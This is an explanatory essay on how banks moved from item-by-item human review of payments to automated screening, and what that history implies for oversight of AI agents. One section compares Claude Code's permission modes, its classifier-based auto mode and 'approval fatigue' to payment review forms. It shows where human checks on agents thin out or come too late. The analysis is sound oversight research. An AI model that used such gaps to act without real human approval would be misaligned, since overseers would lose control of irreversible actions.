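# How human review was removed from payment processing, and what that predicts for oversight of AI agents

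## How a payment is processed and what counts as human review

Payment processing is the work that banks, card companies and their suppliers do to move money from a payer to a payee. Bank staff once did much of it by hand. They read checks, compared signatures, approved card purchases over the telephone and released large transfers one at a time. Machines now do most of this work, and people mainly handle payments that are large, suspicious or in dispute. Companies that build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or buying goods, must now decide which actions a person should approve first, and banks have been making a similar choice for decades. To learn from the banks' record, we need to know at which stages a person could look at a payment, what they could see, and whether they could still refuse it.

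### A check

A check is a written order from an account holder telling a bank to pay someone. Suppose a customer of a bank in Maine writes one to a shop in California. The shop deposits it with its own bank, where a teller can see the check and the person depositing it but knows nothing about the Maine account. The California bank then sends the check east. It may go through a clearinghouse, where banks exchange the checks they hold on one another, through a correspondent (a bank that provides services to other banks) or through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Federal Reserve History's *Check Payments* (2023) traces all of these routes. This stage, in which banks exchange payment instructions and work out what each owes, is called clearing. Clerks along the way sorted the checks and added up the amounts. They decided where a check should go next and whether the totals agreed, but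 they could not judge whether the customer had really signed.

In Maine, a bookkeeper decided whether to pay a check. Checks in the United States come under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted with variations. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* describes how a check moves through the paying bank. After sorting and proving (confirming the totals), the check went to the bookkeeper for the customer's account, who examined its form and signature and compared it with the ledger. The commentary describes this as the key point at which the bank decides to pay. The bookkeeper normally also had a specimen of the customer's signature. Cash that the customer deposited on Monday did not count toward covering a check until Tuesday morning, because the record took time to reach the bookkeeper.

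Authorization means the decision, before a payment is made, that it may go ahead, and for a check the bookkeeper took it. (Usage varies. In the OCC's *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, "authorization" is the payer's instruction and "approval" is the bank's confirmation that the account can cover it.)

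Settlement is the transfer of money that discharges what banks owe each other, and with checks it could happen before the bookkeeper had looked at the check. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, a reference work from a committee of central banks, describes only *final* settlement as irrevocable and unconditional. The Maine bank could settle provisionally on the day a check arrived and take the money back until its "midnight deadline", which Public.Law's *Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-104* defines as midnight on the next banking day after the bank receives the check. If a check came by post on Monday, the bank had until the end of Tuesday to return it. Otherwise the check counted as paid, whether or not the bookkeeper had finished reviewing it.

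The law did not specify how much review the bookkeeper had to do. The New York State Senate's *Process of Posting* lists the usual steps by which a bank decides to pay a check and records the payment. Verifying the signature is listed first, but the process has to include only "one or more" of the steps, as the bank determines. Courts had to decide whether a bank that skipped signatures had been careless.

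The paper check now seldom travels to Maine. The shop or its bank turns it into a digital image, and machines read the magnetic ink line along the bottom. By 2021, customers were depositing 52 percent of checks as images, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Check Services*. At the paying bank, fraud screening has replaced much of the bookkeeper's work. It sorts payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent.

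The Federal Reserve's *In-Clearing Check Fraud Prevention* gives an example. Several checks for more than $20,000 each arrived within a day, all drawn on one customer's account. Software flagged them because the check numbers were out of range, the amounts were above the customer's average, and the account had never paid those payees. A fraud analyst saw that the signatures did not match the customer's and contacted the customer, who had not written the checks. The bank returned them. The analyst did roughly what the bookkeeper used to do, but with much more information and for far fewer checks.

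### A card purchase

With a card, authorization comes at the start, while the customer is still at the counter. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007) reconstructs a 1968 purchase with a BankAmericard, the card that later became Visa. If the price was below the merchant's floor limit, the merchant could accept the card without asking for authorization, and no bank employee took part in the decision. The limit was typically $50 for an ordinary shop, or $100 if the customer's card carried a star.

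For a purchase above the limit, the merchant telephoned an authorization center. The operator read the first digits of the card number to see which bank had issued the card. If it was the operator's own bank, the operator searched a printed list of stolen and blocked cards, then looked in a large binder for the customer's sheet, which showed the balance, the credit limit and the history of purchases and payments. The operator then checked a handwritten list of authorizations given since the sheets were printed. If everything was in order, the operator read out a code and the merchant copied it onto the sales draft, the slip that recorded the purchase. For another bank's card, the operator had to telephone or telex that bank and wait. According to sources from the time, the average authorization took between five and twenty minutes.

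The operator knew the account but could not see the customer. The merchant, who could see both the customer and the card, was supposed to compare the signature on the draft with the one on the card, though Stearns notes that few did. If an authorized purchase turned out to be fraudulent, a merchant who had followed the rules still got paid, and the issuing bank took the loss.

Clearing and settlement came afterwards and happened separately. The merchant deposited the drafts and received credit at once. The merchant's bank then totaled the drafts for each issuing bank and claimed the total through the check system, while the drafts themselves went by mail. The issuing bank often had to pay before the drafts arrived. By the time its clerks could see what the customer had bought, it was too late to approve or decline the purchase. They could reconcile the totals and charge the accounts. They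 could also return a loss to the merchant through a chargeback if they could prove that the merchant had skipped a required authorization or ignored a warning about the card. The cardholder saw the purchase last, on the monthly statement.

The route is much the same today, except that a computer now does the job of the operator with the binder. According to the OCC, the merchant's system sends the card details to the merchant's bank or its processor, which passes them through the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank's answer returns by the same route.

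### Six forms of human review

The people in these two stories were all reviewing payments, but they saw different shares of them and at different moments.

| Form | What the person looks at | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item review | Every payment, before it takes effect | A bookkeeper examines each check that reaches the paying bank |
| Threshold review | Only payments above a set amount or risk | A telephone operator hears only about card purchases above the floor limit |
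| Sample review | A random share of payments | A clerk pulls one check in every hundred at random and compares the signature |
| Exception review | Only payments that a machine has set aside | A fraud analyst examines checks that screening software has flagged |
| After-the-fact review | Payments that have already taken effect | A cardholder reads the monthly statement |
| System review | The screening system, not single payments | An auditor tests whether a bank's fraud controls work |

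Real arrangements mix these types of review, and the reviewer need not work for a bank. Mascoma Bank's *Positive Pay Customer User Guide* (2024) describes reverse positive pay, a service in which business customers should log in every day, view the checks that have come in for payment and pick out any to return. The customer now does the item-by-item review that the bank's bookkeeper used to do. The customer may also ask the bank to set a maximum amount, which changes this to threshold review because alerts then go out only for checks above that amount.

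It is not certain that a person reviews flagged checks. J.P. Morgan's *Check fraud protection* describes an interface through which a customer's computer systems can fetch flagged checks and send back decisions to pay or return them. Either an employee or a program may make those decisions.

### What "removal" can mean

A bank can remove human review in three ways, and they do not have to happen together.

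People may see fewer items. Raising a floor limit has this effect because every purchase between the old limit and the new one no longer goes to an operator. Software that approves checks it rates as very probably genuine has the same effect, and the Federal Reserve suggests using it to reduce the number that reach analysts.

People may also spend less time on each item. A bookkeeper who processes 1,000 checks in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and one who processes 4,000 has about seven. The bank could record every check as examined in both cases. This kind of removal is the hardest to find in documents because the written procedure stays the same when reviewers give each item less attention.

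Finally, the reviewer may lose the power to stop the payment. A bank loses that power if it doesn't notice a forgery before the midnight deadline, and the Community Bankers Association of Illinois (2025) has asked federal regulators for a longer return period because banks need more time to discover fraud. Some instant payments have no return period. On the RTP network, a US service owned by a consortium of banks, a payment is irrevocable once sent, according to the OCC. Staff could carefully examine every such payment a minute later, but they could only try to recover the money. Chargebacks and refunds are useful, but they only determine who bears a loss that has already happened.

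A bank that moves its staff from routine checks to the riskiest tenth of payments reviews fewer payments but may well spend more time on each. Whether customers are worse off depends on how well the bank identifies risky payments, which a count of reviewed payments doesn't measure.

### AI agents and permission prompts

A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent that works on software. A developer describes a task, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. Before many of these actions, the program can stop and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite" with the command itself, `npm test`. The developer can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for that kind of command, approve it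 and switch to "auto mode", or refuse. The Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and the developer's instructions to the model do not change what the program allows.

Like the telephone operator in 1968, the developer must answer before the action goes ahead, but the developer has less information. The operator could check the request against a sheet on the customer and a list of stolen cards. The developer has a command, a short description and a memory of the task. `npm test` runs a script named in one of the project's files, and the example prompt does not show that script.

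Claude Code's permission modes together cover most of the six forms. Manual mode is closest to item-by-item review, but it lets the agent run read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. Strictly, then, it is threshold review, with the threshold set by type of action instead of by amount. Answering "don't ask again" to a command changes the threshold, and the saved rule applies to later sessions in the same project. In acceptEdits mode, the agent changes files in its working folder without asking and the developer reads the changes afterwards, which is after-the-fact review.

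Auto mode amounts to exception review. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, acts as an automated approver, allowing or blocking actions in place of the developer. Routine file edits in the working folder skip the classifier too. The developer can look through recently blocked actions and approve them, and ordinary prompts resume if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. An administrator who studies and adjusts the classifier's rules is doing system review. None of the modes shows the developer a random sample of actions. Plan mode doesn't fit these categories well, because the developer approves a written plan and can then let the agent carry out many separate actions under that one approval.

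All three kinds of removal can occur here too. When Anthropic announced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default required approval for every file write and every shell command. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or VS Code, so a developer who changes no settings reviews fewer actions. Developers may also spend less time on each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click approve so often that they stop paying close attention. Review can also happen after the agent has acted, when a developer can undo many edits but cannot retrieve data that a command has already sent elsewhere.

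### Did review disappear, or did it move?

The question for payments, and then for agents, is whether human review disappeared or moved to another point in the process and another party. Reverse positive pay moved it from the bank's bookkeeper to the business customer. A higher floor limit comes closer to eliminating it, unless somebody catches the bad purchases later on a statement. Software that screens every payment may do better than the clerks did, but it counts as a replacement for human review, not a form of it.

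Human review can also move to another party in name only. The law firm Chapman (2017) reports a dispute over forged checks in which the bank's statements counted as "made available" to a customer because she could reach them online. Her account agreement gave her 30 days to review them. A right to review is easy to hand over, but often nobody has measured whether the new holder uses it.

The evidence is uneven. Institutional and company histories document what changed, when, and the reasons managers gave, but they rarely record how many bad payments the old clerks caught. Court records describe one bank's practice in detail, usually after something went wrong there. Statutes and rules show what banks had to do, which may differ from what they did. Incident reports, like court records, tend to cover failures, since a clerk who stops a bad payment seldom leads to a report.

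Surveys and loss figures provide totals, but their definitions vary between sources. Stearns cites one estimate of $2.2 million for bank card fraud in 1969 and another that puts the losses of Chicago's banks alone at over $25 million in the late 1960s. Banks did not have to disclose such losses, and the estimates did not count the same things. Experiments can isolate why people miss rare bad items, but laboratory volunteers have less at stake than a bookkeeper who could lose a job. Usage records from AI agents can give exact counts of approvals, but they come largely from the companies that sell the agents, and a click on "yes" does not prove that anyone read the command.

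## Institutional histories: how clearing and settlement were automated

In 1950 Bank of America was the largest bank in the world, and its staff could not keep up with its customers' checks. The bank asked the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI, for help. According to SRI's *Banking automation*, customers were opening 23,000 checking accounts a month. Posting an account meant entering its checks and deposits and working out the new balance. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts in an hour, or about 2,000 in an eight-hour day. Branches had to close by 2 p.m. so that staff could finish the day's posting.

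The bank also had trouble keeping bookkeepers. In a branch of 40 people, at least seven spent their days sorting checks, running adding machines and bundling paper. Most were women between 18 and 24, and in some areas turnover reached 100 percent a year. *Scanning And Sorting* (Smith, 2021) takes these details from *The development of the ERMA banking system* (Fisher and McKenney, 1993), which attributes the crisis to both the rising number of checks and the banks' failure to retain staff.

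Other banks had the same problem. *Highways of Commerce* (Medley, 2014), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that Americans wrote 3.5 billion checks in 1939, 8 billion in 1952 and 14.5 billion in 1960. Between 1946 and 1960, employment at financial institutions grew by 65 percent, compared with 20 percent in the whole economy, but banks still could not find enough clerks.

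The bank went to SRI because it had too much paper and too few bookkeepers, and the machine SRI designed dealt with those problems. Fraud was at most a minor reason for the change, although Medley mentions that a clerk comparing signatures was often the only safeguard against it. Medley also mentions that the clerks' files changed constantly because they were in alphabetical order.

### Magnetic ink and ERMA

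SRI first recommended that the bank number its accounts, which didn't require a computer. The bank filed accounts alphabetically, so it had to insert each new customer in the middle of the list. With numbered accounts, it could add new ones at the end. Blank checks at the time didn't identify the account, so the bank also had to start printing account numbers on them.

The next problem was how a machine would read the number. SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking* explains that photoelectric scanning worked in the laboratory but failed on real checks, which banks had covered with stamps and endorsements. SRI's engineers turned to ink containing magnetizable particles, a technique banks call magnetic ink character recognition, or MICR. The reading head responded only to this ink, so a stamp across the number didn't interfere. It could also detect a second check stapled behind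 the first and reject the pair. People could read the printed numerals too, unlike the bar codes IBM was developing.

The machine itself was ERMA, the Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting. Bank of America's brochure *What is ERMA?*, which dates from about 1955 and which the Computer History Museum put online in 2023, describes how the prototype handled a check for $19:

1. An operator typed the amount on a keyboard and dropped the check into a slot, where the machine read the account number.
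2. The machine looked up the balance on a magnetic drum, along with any stop payment order (a customer's instruction not to pay a particular check) and any hold on the funds.
3. If it found a stop order, or if the check would overdraw the account or use held funds, a warning light showed the operator which condition applied, and the machine did not accept the entry. The operator could still pay the check by pressing an "Override" key.
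4. Otherwise the machine subtracted $19, recorded the new balance and stored the details of the check for the monthly statement.
5. At the end of the day it calculated every active account's balance a second time from the previous day's figure and compared the two results. A separate sorter put the checks in order of account number.
6. The checks went back to the branches with a printed list of the day's activity. There, in the brochure's words, staff would "pay the signatures, cancel, and file the checks."

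Before ERMA, a bookkeeper examined the signature and the ledger together. ERMA automated the ledger work but left signature checks to the branch. It also introduced a kind of exception review, because the operator had to think about a check only when the warning light came on. The light responded to balances, holds and stop orders, so a forged check for $19 on a well-funded account would not trigger it, and only the clerk at the branch could catch the forgery.

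The branch clerk also began checking the operator's work. When an operator typed an account number by hand, the machine printed a symbol beside the entry on the list so that the branch could verify the number.

General Electric set up a computer department to build the production machines and replaced SRI's vacuum tubes with transistors. The first system went into service in 1959, and by 1961 seven centers were running. According to Ballistic Research Laboratories' *GE ERMA* (1961), checks arrived in the early evening, the machines processed and sorted them overnight, and the branches had them back early in the morning. The balance had therefore usually changed before anyone at the branch looked at the signature. The bank could still return a forged check before the midnight deadline, but a clerk who objected now had to reverse an entry instead of declining to make one.

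The machines did not work smoothly at first. Ed Thelen, who occasionally helped with General Electric equipment at a Pittsburgh bank, recalls in *ERMA* that bank employees printed amounts in ordinary black ink because it looked the same to them. Some banks' stamps contained iron, which had never mattered before but now made the numbers unreadable if a stamp landed on them. It took many months for the machines to reliably read checks that had passed through other banks.

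Reserve Banks ran their own pilot in 1960, and 98 percent of the checks they processed carried magnetic ink by 1967, according to Medley. Volume and labor had prompted the change, and a rule now penalized holdouts with slower payment. Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1967) warned that after September 1 of that year the Federal Reserve would treat a check without a magnetic routing number as a "noncash item", which took longer to collect.

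People still had to type the handwritten amount of each check and print it in magnetic ink before a computer could read it. *Appendix C* of the examiners' handbook from the FFIEC, the council that coordinates US bank supervision, describes operators who encode each item, decide whether it is a debit or a credit, and classify it by type. These operators handled every check, but their job was to copy the amount correctly, not to decide whether the bank should pay.

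### How much faster was it?

Federal Reserve History reports that around 1950, one operator could handle 1,300 checks an hour on a mechanical "proofing" machine, which let the same person sort checks and add up their amounts. Magnetic ink raised the rate to 33,000 checks an hour per employee, and eventually to 100,000. Federal Reserve Financial Services repeats the two later figures.

Federal Reserve History cites Medley for the figure of 33,000. In Medley, it is General Electric's advertised speed for ERMA, a machine that could "read, sort and post 550 checking accounts a minute, or 33,000 an hour." The figure is a count of accounts, and it probably doesn't measure what an employee could do. Staffing figures suggest a much smaller gain per person.

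| What the figure measures | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One bookkeeper posting by hand, about 1950 | 245 accounts an hour | SRI |
| One operator at a proofing machine, about 1950 | 1,300 checks an hour | Federal Reserve History |
| One ERMA system, 1959 | 33,000 accounts an hour | General Electric's claim, in Medley |
| All Federal Reserve check staff, 1974 | Roughly 530 to 1,070 checks an hour per employee | Calculated from Federal Reserve History |
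| Cincinnati's Federal Reserve office, 1977 | About 1,700 checks an hour per employee | Calculated from Smith |

The 1974 figure is the Federal Reserve's annual check volume divided by the 7,500 people who worked in check processing at the peak, assuming each worked 2,000 hours a year. Annual volume rose from 8 billion checks in 1970 to 16 billion in 1980. The Cincinnati figure assumes that the office's 37 people worked an eight-hour shift to process half a million checks a night. Both figures average over everyone involved, while 1,300 was the pace of one operator at one machine, so they do not show that productivity fell. They indicate that a sorter running at tens of thousands of checks an hour still needed many people around it.

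The ERMA brochure supports the same conclusion. The prototype's sorter handled 600 checks a minute, but each check had to pass through five times to be put in order, so it sorted only 7,200 an hour. The bank expected nine operators and clerks to run a machine serving 50,000 accounts a day. The same posting would have taken 25 bookkeepers handling 2,000 accounts each. By the bank's projection, ERMA would therefore cut the labor of posting by nearly two thirds, not counting the clerks who still checked signatures and filed checks at the branches. That saving was large, but far smaller than the ratio of 33,000 to 245 would suggest.

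*ERMA Can Do It!* (Spicer 2023), a Computer History Museum history, puts the production system's error rate at about one per 100,000 checks. By 1966 the centers were handling more than 750 million checks a year, which would mean about 7,500 errors a year at that rate. Spicer does not define an error or give a rate for bookkeepers, so we cannot tell from this figure how much accuracy improved. The rate also seems to measure whether the machine processed a check correctly, so a forged check charged to the right account for the right amount would count as a success.

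### Payments without checks

The number of checks the Federal Reserve handled doubled between 1960 and 1970 and doubled again by 1980, although some people in the industry had expected computers to eliminate the check. George Mitchell, a Federal Reserve governor, predicted in 1965 that check use as people knew it would largely disappear within a few years.

The alternative Mitchell promoted, the automated clearing house (ACH), did catch on for regular payments such as wages and mortgages. In 1968, clearinghouses in San Francisco and Los Angeles formed a committee to develop one, and within four years similar associations had formed across the country. An employer's bank supplied an electronic list of payments, the clearing house sorted them by receiving bank, and each receiving bank credited its customers. At first the lists were on magnetic tapes, which the Federal Reserve moved through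 the network it already used to deliver paper checks.

The government wanted to cut the cost of its own payments. In 1975 the Air Force began sending the Reserve Banks tapes with pay information for about 270,000 people. Medley reports that the Treasury estimated more than 6.5 million federal workers would be paid this way by the end of 1976.

An ACH payment has no signature for a clerk to inspect and no paper to sort. In a payroll office, somebody still prepares the list of payments and somebody approves it, but one approval can cover thousands of payments. A mortgage customer can authorize the lender once to collect every month, instead of deciding to write each check. This standing permission replaces the customer's item-by-item review with after-the-fact review, because the customer usually has the first chance to notice a wrong amount after it has left the account.

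### September 2001 and Check 21

Magnetic ink sped up sorting, but paper checks still had to travel to the paying bank. In 1996, the Federal Reserve was running about 50 aircraft a night to carry checks. That year, the head of Congress's investigative agency told lawmakers that the Federal Reserve's check staff were "basically doing it as they did 20, 30 years ago". Banks could already exchange electronic copies, but only if both sides agreed. Without an agreement, the bank that had accepted a check did not receive final payment until the original reached the paying bank.

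After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government closed US airspace, which grounded the planes that carried checks. The Federal Reserve sent about three quarters of its normal check volume by road, which added 12 to 24 hours to clearing. It also promised to credit banks immediately for the checks they sent in, even though it could not yet collect from the paying banks. The amount credited but not yet collected, known as float, rose above $47 billion, compared with about $700 million on an average day that year. When flights resumed on the evening of September 13, one courier, AirNet Systems, carried 500,000 pounds of checks in a night, five times its usual load. Electronic payments continued largely as normal throughout.

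Federal Reserve History describes the September 11 attacks as a particular motive for the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act (Check 21), which President George W. Bush signed in October 2003. Medley's chronology gives them a smaller role. The Federal Reserve had proposed the change in 2001, before the attacks, to make check clearing cheaper and faster. In December, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, sent Congress a revised proposal that added the grounding of aircraft as an argument, but Congress did not seriously consider the idea until September 2002. AirNet, whose business depended on flying paper checks, opposed it, and consumer groups worried that someone could collect the same check twice. The grounding probably helped the proposal pass, but the savings on transport and labor already gave banks enough reason to want it.

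The law created the "substitute check", a printed copy of the check's image that has the same legal force as the original. A bank in California could now keep the original, send the image east, and have a copy printed near any paying bank that insisted on paper. Banks could still refuse images, but the original no longer had to be shipped to them. By 2010 the Federal Reserve was receiving 98.4 percent of its checks electronically.

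The switch to check images eliminated far more jobs at the Federal Reserve than the arrival of ERMA had. The Federal Reserve cut 5,000 jobs in check clearing and went from 45 sites processing paper checks to one. Most of these workers had sorted, filed and mailed checks, and had never decided whether a bank should pay. Software could now carry the image, but people still had to trace missing items, deal with duplicates and enter the amount when the software could not read the handwriting. A clerk at the paying bank could still look at the signature, but only on a screen, and could not examine the paper for signs of alteration.

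### Wire transfers: from operators to computers

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money between banks, began with telegraph operators. From 1918 the Reserve Banks had their own leased lines, and operators sent payment instructions in Morse code. A clerk in one city debited the sending bank, and a clerk in another credited the receiving bank after checking that the message was genuine. The average time to collect and settle a check sent from New York to other major cities fell from 5.3 days in 1912 to 2.4 in 1918. According to Federal Reserve History, historians credit settlement by wire more than shorter routes for paper checks.

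Teleprinters later replaced Morse code, and around 1970 the Reserve Banks began routing messages through a central computer in Culpeper, Virginia, so clerks no longer had to retype each message for the next office. Later systems also updated the accounts. By the mid-1980s the Atlanta Fed was using one computer for both wire transfers and ACH payments, as a photograph in Medley shows.

The New York banks automated the other main route for large dollar payments in 1970, when their clearinghouse opened the Clearing House Interbank Payments System, or CHIPS. Until then, messengers had carried official bank checks between offices to pay for foreign exchange and other international business. With CHIPS, an operator at the sending bank entered the payment at a terminal, and another employee could check it before releasing it. Payment volume was the main reason for automating both routes. Automation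 replaced the messengers and telegraph clerks, but people still decided whether to release a payment.

People also had to repair faulty messages. If a payment order names a company but its account number is missing a digit, a computer cannot post it. The order goes to a repair queue, where a clerk looks up the company, fills in the number and sends the payment on. CHIPS reduced this work by giving banks' customers identification numbers, much as SRI had replaced names with account numbers. Repair is a form of exception review, but the software selects payments because they are incomplete, so a fraudulent payment with every field correctly filled in never reaches the clerk.

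Fedwire moved the full amount of each payment between banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve, and the transfer was final. CHIPS added up payments during the day and settled only the difference between what each bank had sent and received. Suppose Bank A sends $100 million to Bank B, B sends $90 million to Bank C, and C sends $80 million to A. The payments total $270 million, but at the end of the day A owes only $20 million, and B and C are each due $10 million.

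Netting lets banks make large payments with little cash. It also means that each bank lends to the others until settlement, often without anyone having decided to. If A fails before paying and the clearinghouse cancels all of A's payments, only B's $90 million payment to C remains. B expected to receive $10 million and now has to find $90 million.

### Herstatt, 1974

A bank failure in West Germany showed that a payment could go wrong even if every clerk handled it correctly. On June 26, 1974, the authorities withdrew the license of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. They acted at 3:30 in the afternoon, after German banks had finished their payments for the day, but when it was only 10:30 in the morning in New York.

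Several banks had bought dollars from Herstatt. They had irrevocably paid in Deutsche marks that morning and expected the dollars later in the day. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York then stopped all payments from Herstatt's account. The other banks did not receive their dollars and were left with only a claim on a bankrupt firm. Over the next three days, the gross value of payments through New York's clearing system fell by an estimated 60 percent because banks were afraid to pay first.

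More careful review of each payment would have helped little. A clerk in Frankfurt could confirm the amount, the account and the signature on the instruction, but not that the dollars would arrive several hours later. A dealer with doubts about Herstatt could have refused to trade with it, but would have had to do so days before the payment.

A full remedy came 28 years later, in September 2002, when CLS Bank opened. Large banks founded it to settle currency trades. Both banks in a trade send CLS their instructions, which must match. CLS holds accounts for its members in each currency, and its computers exchange the two sides of a trade simultaneously or leave both unsettled. If one bank fails to deliver dollars, the other keeps its euros. Members' staff still have to fund their accounts on time and resolve instructions that don't match, but nobody has to decide whether it is safe to pay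 first.

### The Bank of New York, 1985

The Bank of New York handled government bonds for many of the firms that traded them. When another bank delivered bonds to it over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's computer automatically took the price from the Bank of New York's account. The bank normally passed the bonds on to their buyers within hours and got the money back in the same way.

On November 20 and 21, 1985, the Bank of New York's software failed, and the bank could no longer send bonds out. According to contemporary accounts, the cause was a counter that could not go above 32,767, the largest number a signed 16-bit integer can hold. Bonds kept arriving, and each delivery took more money from the bank's account. The overdraft reached about $32 billion. The bank could not clear it by the end of the day and borrowed about $23 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, against collateral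 of about $36 billion. Its capital was around $1 billion. The interest came to roughly $5 million, and the bank repaid the loan once programmers had repaired the software.

No employee of the Bank of New York approved the incoming deliveries, and the bank had no practical way to refuse them one at a time. A clerk processing securities by hand would have noticed undelivered bonds piling up and could have stopped accepting more, but could never have handled the normal volume. People became involved again when a decision arose that no program covered, most importantly whether the central bank should make a very large loan to a solvent bank with broken software.

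The incident strengthened the case for automatic limits, but the Federal Reserve had announced its policy on them six months earlier, in May 1985. From March 1986 it capped how far a bank could overdraw its account during the day, generally in proportion to the bank's capital. CHIPS had introduced limits in 1984 on how much each bank would accept from any other, and added a cap on what each bank could owe to the whole network. The CHIPS computer checked every payment against these limits and held back any that would exceed them. Credit officers now set limits in advance, whereas previously they might have judged a large payment as it came up. The Federal Reserve's limits were less automatic at first. For most banks, its staff checked compliance afterwards and spoke to those that had exceeded their caps.

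Central banks in other countries moved from netting to real-time gross settlement, in which a computer settles each payment separately and finally as soon as the sender has enough money or credit. Three central banks had such a system in 1985, and more than 90 had one by the end of 2006. Under this system, Bank B in the earlier example would receive the $100 million from A before relying on it to pay C, and A's later failure could not undo the payment.

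Gross settlement is safer, but it makes mistaken payments final as quickly as correct ones. When payments settled at the end of the day, staff who noticed a wrong one at noon might still have had time to withdraw it. Under gross settlement, they must catch it before release or ask the recipient to return it. CHIPS adopted a compromise in 2001. It began holding payments in a queue while an algorithm looked for sets that could offset one another and settled them with finality during the day. The algorithm took over much of the work of deciding when each payment should go. Bank staff still choose which payments are urgent and investigate those that do not go through.

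### What institutional histories leave out

The organizations that built these systems also wrote much of their history, and they tend to describe the systems favorably. SRI calls its first ERMA "reliable and accurate", but Spicer, writing for the museum that holds the production machine, says the prototype "never fully functioned reliably" and that General Electric could reuse little if any of it. In 1956, SRI ran the prototype on one branch's accounts for three months, alongside the bank's own records. That test is better evidence than a press demonstration, but it was limited to a single branch, and General Electric redesigned the machine before the bank depended on it.

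Throughput figures for ERMA also need careful reading. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* gives its capacity as 32,000 accounts a day when the bank introduced it and 50,000 by September 1959. At the advertised rate of 33,000 an hour, 50,000 would take less than two hours. Spicer reports that Bank of America processed more than two billion checks a year in 1948, yet its ERMA centers, which served nearly every branch, handled 750 million in 1966. These two totals cannot measure the same thing, and only the 1966 figure fits the rest of the account.

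The histories contain little about the bookkeepers. Bank of America's president told reporters in 1955 that automation would let some staff move to work where a human touch was more useful. According to Pantelidou's *ERMA*, a study of the system's effect on the bank's buildings and organization, the system replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, mostly women. None of these works records what work they did next. Increment's *ERMA's whiz kids* found that SRI's website did not name any of the women in its photograph of the project team.

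Institutional histories also seldom ask what banks would have done without ERMA. Joseph Weizenbaum, who led the programming at General Electric and later became a critic of computing, suggested in 1985 that banks might have had to decentralize or organize by region. Smaller banks might have kept more of the clerks who knew their customers, at a higher cost per check. We cannot test that, but it suggests that the growth in check volume was partly a choice. ERMA let Bank of America resume opening branches, and Pantelidou counts 238 new ones.

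The most serious omission in these histories, for judging human review, is how many bad checks people stopped. They give figures for accounts posted, checks sorted and jobs cut, but not for the forged signatures that branch clerks found after the checks came back each morning.

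## Court records: how banks stopped inspecting signatures on checks

After Bank of America's ERMA machines took over posting checks, branch clerks still compared the signatures. By the 1980s many American banks had stopped doing so for all but their larger checks. Customers who had lost money to forgers sued, and the banks had to tell judges which signatures they no longer inspected, what inspection had cost, and how much forgery they thought it had prevented. The institutional histories don't include these figures, but the banks provided them while trying to win lawsuits.

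### The duty to know a customer's signature

Courts traditionally expected a bank to recognize its customers' signatures. In *Wilder Binding Co. v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank* (1988), the Appellate Court of Illinois cited several rulings to that effect, including a 1977 Nebraska ruling that called the duty "elementary". Greenberg's *The Law of Negotiable Instruments and Bank Collections Undergoes Major Changes* cites a much older English case, *Price v. Neal* (1762), for the underlying rule that a bank paying a check takes the risk that someone has forged the customer's signature.

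In practice, this duty determined who paid for a forgery, not what procedures a bank had to follow. A forged signature doesn't count as the customer's, so the bank has no valid order to pay and cannot take the money from the account. The bank bore the loss whether its clerk had studied an excellent forgery for ten minutes or never looked at it. Banks had a reason to inspect signatures as long as their clerks prevented losses larger than the cost of employing them.

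Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code moved part of this risk to the customer. New York still uses the older version of the section, which the New York State Senate's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration* (2014) sets out. It works like this:

1. When the bank makes a statement and the paid checks available, the customer must examine them with reasonable care and promptness, and report any forgery.
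2. If the customer fails to do so and the same person forges more checks, the customer bears the later ones. These are the checks the bank pays after the customer has had a reasonable time to look, at most 14 days, and before the bank hears of the problem.
3. If the customer proves that the bank lacked "ordinary care" in paying those later checks, the bank bears them after all.
4. After a year the customer can no longer claim for a forged signature, however careless the bank was.

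Suppose an employee forges a $500 check every week from the start of January, and the first bank statement listing a forged check arrives on February 1. The bank normally bears the loss on forged checks it pays until about February 15. If the employer doesn't read its statements until July, it bears the loss on the next 20 or so checks, about $10,000. But if the employer can prove that the bank was careless, the bank bears that loss too, even if the employer was far more careless.

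A bank that had stopped inspecting signatures therefore had to show that it had still used ordinary care. The Code did not define the term, but following "general banking usage", meaning the common practice of banks in the area, counted as ordinary care unless the customer showed that the practice was unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair.

### Medford: no review under $5,000

In the autumn of 1980, the bookkeeper of an Oregon irrigation district forged the manager's name on several checks. Western Bank's computer paid them, as it did every check under $5,000 unless it found a hold or a stop payment order. It set larger checks aside for a person to inspect. The bank said in *Medford Irr. Dist. v. Western Bank* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 1984) that inspecting signatures had cost about $200,000 a year and caught few forgeries, and that most banks of its size also paid smaller checks without inspecting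 them.

The district conceded that it had failed to supervise the bookkeeper or review its statements, but it won without a trial. The court held that a bank's procedure must "reasonably relate to the detection of unauthorized signatures", and that a computer that ignored signatures on checks under $5,000 did not meet this standard. It did not require the bank to look at every signature. But it did not think the policy was ordinary care merely because it might be prudent business or because most banks might follow it.

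One of the bank's officers had examined the forged checks and believed they would have fooled a clerk. The court considered this irrelevant, because a bank that had not used ordinary care had no defense left. The ruling therefore did not settle whether inspection would have stopped this bookkeeper.

### Zapata: what inspection cost and what it saved

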